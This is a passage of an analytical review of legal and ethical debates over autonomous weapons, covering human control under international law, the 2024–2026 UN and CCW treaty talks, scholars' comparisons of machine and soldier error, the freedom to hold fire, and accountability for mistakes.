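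Shany and Shereshevsky worry more about the second consequence, uncertainty. If humanitarian lawyers may derive new duties from the principle of humanity, military lawyers may also use the principle of military necessity to justify new permissions. A government might then claim a right to attack a militant group's financial assets or to withhold consent to relief operations. Soldiers also follow clear rules more reliably than broad principles. For these reasons, they would prefer states to write a specific rule.

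Failing that, they think human rights law offers a firmer basis. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, issued a general comment on the right to life. It says that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, and that states should not develop or use them unless they have established that their use conforms with that right.

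The usual objection to relying on human rights law is that the law of armed conflict takes priority on the battlefield because it is more specialised. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that the law of armed conflict does not address how autonomous weapons affect dignity, just as it barely addresses privacy and data protection, for which scholars already turn to human rights law. They argue that human rights law can therefore require human control without conflicting with the law of armed conflict.

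The argument is ingenious, and they acknowledge its weaknesses. The committee raised questions without answering them. Human rights law has almost never governed targeting decisions in combat, and they are unsure that states would accept it there. Most of the rights involved can also be overridden for strong enough reasons, including a machine's better compliance with the law of war. The argument might therefore place a heavy burden of justification on a government that fields such weapons, without prohibiting them.

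### What governments have said since 2020

Jensen's evidence came mostly from a few governments in 2019. That year the CCW states also endorsed guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. Boulanin and colleagues observe that this principle does not specify how far people may rely on a machine in meeting that responsibility.

The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report collected governments' views. Many wanted a binding treaty that would secure human control, while others, including Russia, considered existing law sufficient. The Secretary-General repeated a call for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that operate without human control or oversight "and" cannot be used in compliance with the law of armed conflict. The "and" leaves it unclear whether the absence of control would be objectionable by itself.

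In a 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the CCW states to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 156 states in favour. The resolution is a strong sign of political will, but General Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states.

The most informative evidence for Jensen's legal claim is the CCW chair's summary of April 2026, which Sari analyses alongside a draft text from June. The draft says that human judgment and control are needed to uphold compliance with international law, though not constant direct control. The chair described human judgment and control as a notion specific to autonomous weapons and needed to ensure compliance, not as an obligation under existing law. Several delegations complained that the notion was vague and did not clearly reflect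 an existing rule.

The same delegations readily agreed that such weapons "must only" be used in accordance with the law of armed conflict, because they all regarded that as an existing duty. That they agreed on this duty but not on whether the law already requires human control supports Jensen's argument. One provision in the June draft, however, calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari finds it ambiguous, since it could mean that a human must make the assessment or only that a human must answer for it.

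The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript, despite American and Russian resistance reported that day. The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the group's work. By the conference's midpoint, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year.

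Talks on a treaty mandate broke down on 21 November over Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

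This record changes the political picture Jensen described more than the legal one. Support for a binding rule is now very broad, but states can want a rule without believing that one already exists. Some may want a treaty because they think the law has a gap, and others because they want to clarify what it already requires, so the number of supporters does not show how many believe existing law requires human control. The opponents include major military powers, whose practice carries weight in forming customary law on weapons.

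The United States and China may have moved closer on the principle of human control. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even if one had, it might have required only that a commander make the decision to launch, which Jensen would accept.

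### Policy, declarations and law

Whether a promise of human involvement is legally binding depends on its form. The Pentagon's directive is only policy. The 2019 guiding principles and the reported understanding between Trump and Xi are political commitments. A government that broke them would face criticism, and they might also be evidence of what states believe the law is. Only a treaty or a customary rule could make it unlawful to attack a target that no human chose. As of early December 2026, states have adopted no such treaty, and the evidence for a customary rule is weak.

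The distinction had practical consequences in early 2026, when the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused to drop its restriction on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's wording would have excluded a weapon that selects its own targets if the law required a human to choose each one. If Jensen is right, the wording can include such a weapon, so the contract restriction matters a great deal.

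## If a machine complied better than soldiers, would that settle the question?

Jensen's advice to keep developing autonomous weapons depends on his prediction that they will come to follow the law better than soldiers do, but he offered little evidence about how well soldiers follow it now. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, offers much more in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He thinks critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his anger.

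### The case against the human soldier

Heller relies mainly on cognitive psychology. In one study he cites, trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulated scenarios. They ignored base rates and the reliability of their sources, and gave more weight to information that supported their final conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

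Lena Trabucco and Heller had already cited evidence from past wars in *Beyond the Ban* (2022). In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 percent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 Bradley and Abrams armoured vehicles that American forces lost. They also write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan.

That last claim goes further than its source, a 2018 report by the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), an American research organisation. CNA attributes to misidentification about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces, a count that excludes people killed or injured by the Taliban. Because the figure is a share of casualties, it doesn't measure how often soldiers misidentify a target when they attack, which is the rate needed to compare them with a machine.

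The individual cases are still damning. In May 2011, American soldiers in Kunar province attacked girls who were cutting grass with metal sickles, killing one and wounding four. The soldiers had seen four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge near a position from which the enemy had attacked them before. They took the people for men because none wore a headscarf, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The girls were using their headscarves to carry the grass.

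Trabucco and Heller break this case into tasks. The attacker had to recognise civilian clothing, notice the absence of any military sign, and distinguish grass-cutting from building a fighting position and a sickle from a rifle. They think a machine might eventually do better, since it would not be tired or afraid. They also cite an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

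They propose research that would do the same for each legal rule: list the tasks, measure how well machines and soldiers perform them now, estimate how much each could improve, and identify the situations where one outperforms the other. They call their analysis "impressionistic".

Heller would therefore permit a weapon only if it complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. Once it does, he thinks the duty of constant care would require a state to use it where that would reduce civilian harm. He would also replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from the engineer M.L. Cummings. Before the fighting starts, when they have time to think, people would choose a lawful class of target and establish that the weapon can handle the mission. He expects a supervisor watching a screen in combat to trust the machine too much or too little,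 and to question it less as it becomes more reliable.

According to CNA, the international force in Afghanistan began changing its procedures in 2009. Planners considered risks to civilians earlier, placed snipers in advance so that troops would need fewer heavy weapons, and studied what normal daily life looked like in an area. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell, with no apparent harm to its missions. That is a good argument for making decisions early, as Heller wants. Heller also says there is no evident way to substantially reduce the biases that matter most in combat, but the Afghan changes suggest that armies can reduce errors without removing those biases. A fair test would therefore compare a weapon with soldiers working under the best available procedures.

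### Can anyone make the comparison?

The *Harvard National Security Journal* published two replies to Heller in 2025. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo (2025) objects that armed forces mostly combine people with machines, so it makes little sense to ask which is better. People label the training data and decide what counts as suspicious, and the software then influences other people's decisions. An assumption that misled soldiers in Kunar could end up in a target profile.

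Blame for an accident can be hard to divide between a machine and its operator. CNA describes an American air-defence accident in Iraq in 2003, in which a Patriot missile system misclassified a returning Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator, who had not been monitoring the available information, ordered the launchers into operating mode, and seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. A researcher could count this as a machine error or a human one, and the choice would affect the result of any comparison between machines and soldiers.

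Bo also points out that armies keep much of their targeting data secret, so there is no clear benchmark for human error. The machine's accuracy also has two parts, since it must recognise both lawful targets and the people and things it may not attack. A machine that performs well on one sample of data may not perform as well in the next battle.

Elke Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accept that soldiers are flawed but accuse Heller of comparing them with an ideal machine. They want soldiers compared with weapons as armies actually use them. They particularly criticize his figures. One, an accuracy of 94.78 percent, came from a company whose software sorts photographs of consumer products. Another, of nearly 95 percent, came from a promotional video for a system that looks for concealed weapons in places like shopping malls. Neither is strong evidence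 of how accurate a weapon would be on a battlefield where the enemy is hiding.

In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller agrees that governments should distrust companies' claims. He says his standard never depended on those claims, because it applies situation by situation and the state that wants to use a weapon must show that the weapon meets it. He thinks machines may outperform people fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that in close urban fighting this could take decades or never happen. He adds that training has limits for soldiers too, since no exercise can reproduce a real fear of death. He says that if machines never meet the standard, he will join the campaign against them.

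This position is much more cautious than the claim that machines will make war humane, and it answers the charge of blind optimism. It does less to answer Bo, because the state would normally make the comparison itself, in a weapons review it need not publish, using human error rates it may never have collected. Heller replies that psychologists have studied decisions under stress and that armies know how accurately soldiers shoot, but shooting accuracy doesn't show how often soldiers choose the wrong person to shoot.

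It is also hard to know which answers are right. Elliot Winter, a legal scholar whom Heller cites, wrote in 2020 that machines could recognise things as well as people could. In 2022 he still thought machine judgment was lagging. Both assessments predate today's AI models, so they are evidence only about the technology of that time.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist whom Jensen quotes, points out that vague legal standards give a learning system no exact labels. Better models would not remove this difficulty. Testers can check whether a vehicle was a truck or a tank, but they have no such fact to check when deciding whether ten expected civilian deaths would be excessive for the sake of one bridge. They could ask a panel of officers, but if the machine matched the panel, they would learn only that its answers agree with theirs. Heller's comparison therefore works better for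 distinction than for proportionality.

Even within distinction, the argument works better for some cases than others. Heller argues that the rules mostly depend on visible things such as uniforms, white flags and raised hands, but he concedes that some situations, such as two boys playing with toy guns, need human judgment. Trabucco and Heller suggest letting a weapon attack only categories of target that are unquestionably lawful. That would make mistakes less likely, but the weapon would replace soldiers only in the easier cases.

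### Fewer errors per attack, more errors in all

Suppose we could compare soldiers with a machine and found that the machine complied better. In an invented example, soldiers carry out 100 attacks and misidentify the target in 8. An autonomous weapon misidentifies the target in 3 of every 100 attacks, but because it is cheap and fast, its owner uses it for 1,000 attacks.

| | Attacks | Errors per 100 attacks | Total errors |
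|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| Machine | 1,000 | 3 | 30 |

The error rate has fallen by more than half, but the number of wrongly attacked targets has almost quadrupled. At these rates, the machine does less total harm only if it makes at most 266 attacks for every 100 that soldiers would have made.

So a weapon can pass Heller's test in every attack and still leave more civilians dead. It doesn't follow that the weapon is worse. If soldiers would otherwise have made the same 1,000 attacks, they would have misidentified 80 targets. The extra attacks might shorten the war, or hit targets of little importance. The example also treats all errors as equal, although one may destroy an empty truck and another a full bus. But it does show that an error rate is not enough, and that someone also has to ask how the weapon will change the number of attacks.

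CNA gives a related warning from the early years of self-driving cars. In one study, they were five times more likely than ordinary cars to be in a crash, though never at fault, because they obeyed the rules of the road but did not anticipate bad human driving. A machine can follow the rules and still fail to avoid harm, which matters for a claim framed in terms of compliance.

Heller accepts a version of the worry about numbers when it is applied to whole wars. Public support for a war falls as a country's own soldiers die, and research he cites found that it also falls as foreign civilians die. A weapon that reduced both kinds of death might make democracies more willing to fight. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, and in his conclusion he calls the dilemma a tragedy. He still does not think the objection justifies a ban, because a ban would force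 states acting in self-defence to risk soldiers unnecessarily, and because the same argument would justify banning most of the precise or long-range weapons of the past century.

### What recent wars add

Most of the recent evidence in this debate concerns decision-support systems. Bo relies on reporting by +972 Magazine about Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military has used to generate targets in Gaza. One source told the magazine that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male. Schwarz and Renic cite a Bloomberg report on Project Maven, an American targeting programme, in which a person could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

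If these reports are accurate, they are strong evidence that human approval can be nearly meaningless. They also show how software can raise the number of attacks, as in the invented example. But a person still formally made the decision in both systems, so a critic of autonomous weapons can say that the software misled that person, while Heller can say that the person failed to check it. Heller argues that deference to a machine is harmful only when the machine is wrong. On that view, its recommendations should be judged by how often they were wrong compared with those of analysts working without it, and the two reports don't include that comparison.

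The February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, does not by itself establish that AI was involved. The case would count against autonomous weapons only if one had selected the school, and against decision-support software only if the software had proposed the school as a target or helped to keep it on a target list. An investigator would then have to distinguish a software fault from an old or mistaken record that a human analyst might also have trusted, and from carelessness by whoever approved the strike. Even a clear finding against the software would concern a team of people and machines, which is Bo's subject, and would not show how a weapon that chooses its own targets compares with a soldier.

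There is less evidence about autonomous weapons themselves. Heller mentions Russian Lancet and Ukrainian Punisher drones, which can attack without further human intervention. But he acknowledges that it was unclear whether either side had used them that way, since a person normally supervises their missions.

### The freedom to hold fire

Apart from their legal case for human control, Shany and Shereshevsky make a moral one, which they mean to hold even if machines follow the law better than soldiers. They argue that the law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, so a soldier who may kill can decide not to, while an autonomous weapon would systematically use force up to the legal limit. They think the human freedom to use less force is essential to dignity and to keeping some humanity in war.

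One reply is that engineers could program restraint. A commander could tell a weapon to ignore soldiers who are asleep or running away, though the law generally allows attacks on both. This would save lives, and it means a machine need not attack everyone it legally could. But the commander would be setting a general rule in advance. Shany and Shereshevsky value a person's ability to make an exception, including one nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

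Heller, answering similar arguments by earlier writers, doubts that soldiers' ability to show mercy does much good. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees the people it might spare. Figures from the Vietnam War indicate that about 90 percent of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat. He also recalls a story from Anzio in the Second World War. British soldiers spotted a German enjoying the spring day and scared him off instead of shooting him, which angered their sergeant because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Mercy to one soldier can get other people killed, and the freedom to show it also lets soldiers murder prisoners.

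These are good reasons to doubt that human discretion makes war less deadly overall, but they don't quite answer the argument that the freedom has value in itself. Its defenders still have to say how much it is worth. If a machine would kill fewer civilians, keeping soldiers in its place would mean more civilian deaths for the sake of a choice that usually benefits enemy combatants. The argument seems strongest against weapons that seek out individual people, and weak against a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because there is nobody to spare.

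### Who answers for a mistake?

Jensen believes that autonomous weapons leave no gap in accountability, because the people around them keep their legal duties. He wrote about war crimes and battlefield AI again in a 2024 article with Makayla Beitler. He is right about the duties, but a duty to take precautions is different from criminal guilt. When a weapon goes wrong in a way that nobody foresaw, everyone involved may have had duties without anyone having the intent, the knowledge or even the recklessness that a war crime requires.

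Heller admits that this gap exists but argues that it already exists for soldiers. Someone who fires at an ambulance, honestly believing it is a tank, has not committed a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. He therefore thinks the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if they make such mistakes more often than people do. The invented example shows that "more often" could refer to the rate of mistakes or to their number. The machine's error rate of 3 percent is lower than the soldiers' 8 percent, but the machine makes 30 errors for which perhaps nobody is guilty, instead of 8.

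He also thinks that having many people involved can help prosecutors. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of police officers. The officer who launched it may not have known about the flaw, but a programmer who tested the software may have, and a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. Prosecutors also don't always need to name the individual offender before they charge a commander. In the Naser Orić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges held in 2006 that it can be enough to show that the offenders belonged to a unit under the commander's control. The appeals judges overturned Orić's convictions in 2008. Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, so a commander cannot be guilty of failing to punish a weapon.

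Bo agrees that soldiers' mistakes often go unpunished but objects to Heller's use of this as the standard for new weapons. What armies call a mistake may result from poor intelligence, unrealistic casualty estimates and pressure from above, with each person able to blame someone else. AI involves more people and makes causes harder to trace. Courts may also blame the wrong person. Pilots were still held responsible for accidents as automated systems took over more of the flying.

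When Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI targeting system. She expects prosecutors to shift their focus from people who order unlawful attacks to people who fail to supervise a system, and from intended harm to risks the accused should have understood. Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states liable for the harm without proof that any individual committed a crime. This could compensate victims even when nobody is guilty, and it would give governments a financial reason to count their weapons' errors.
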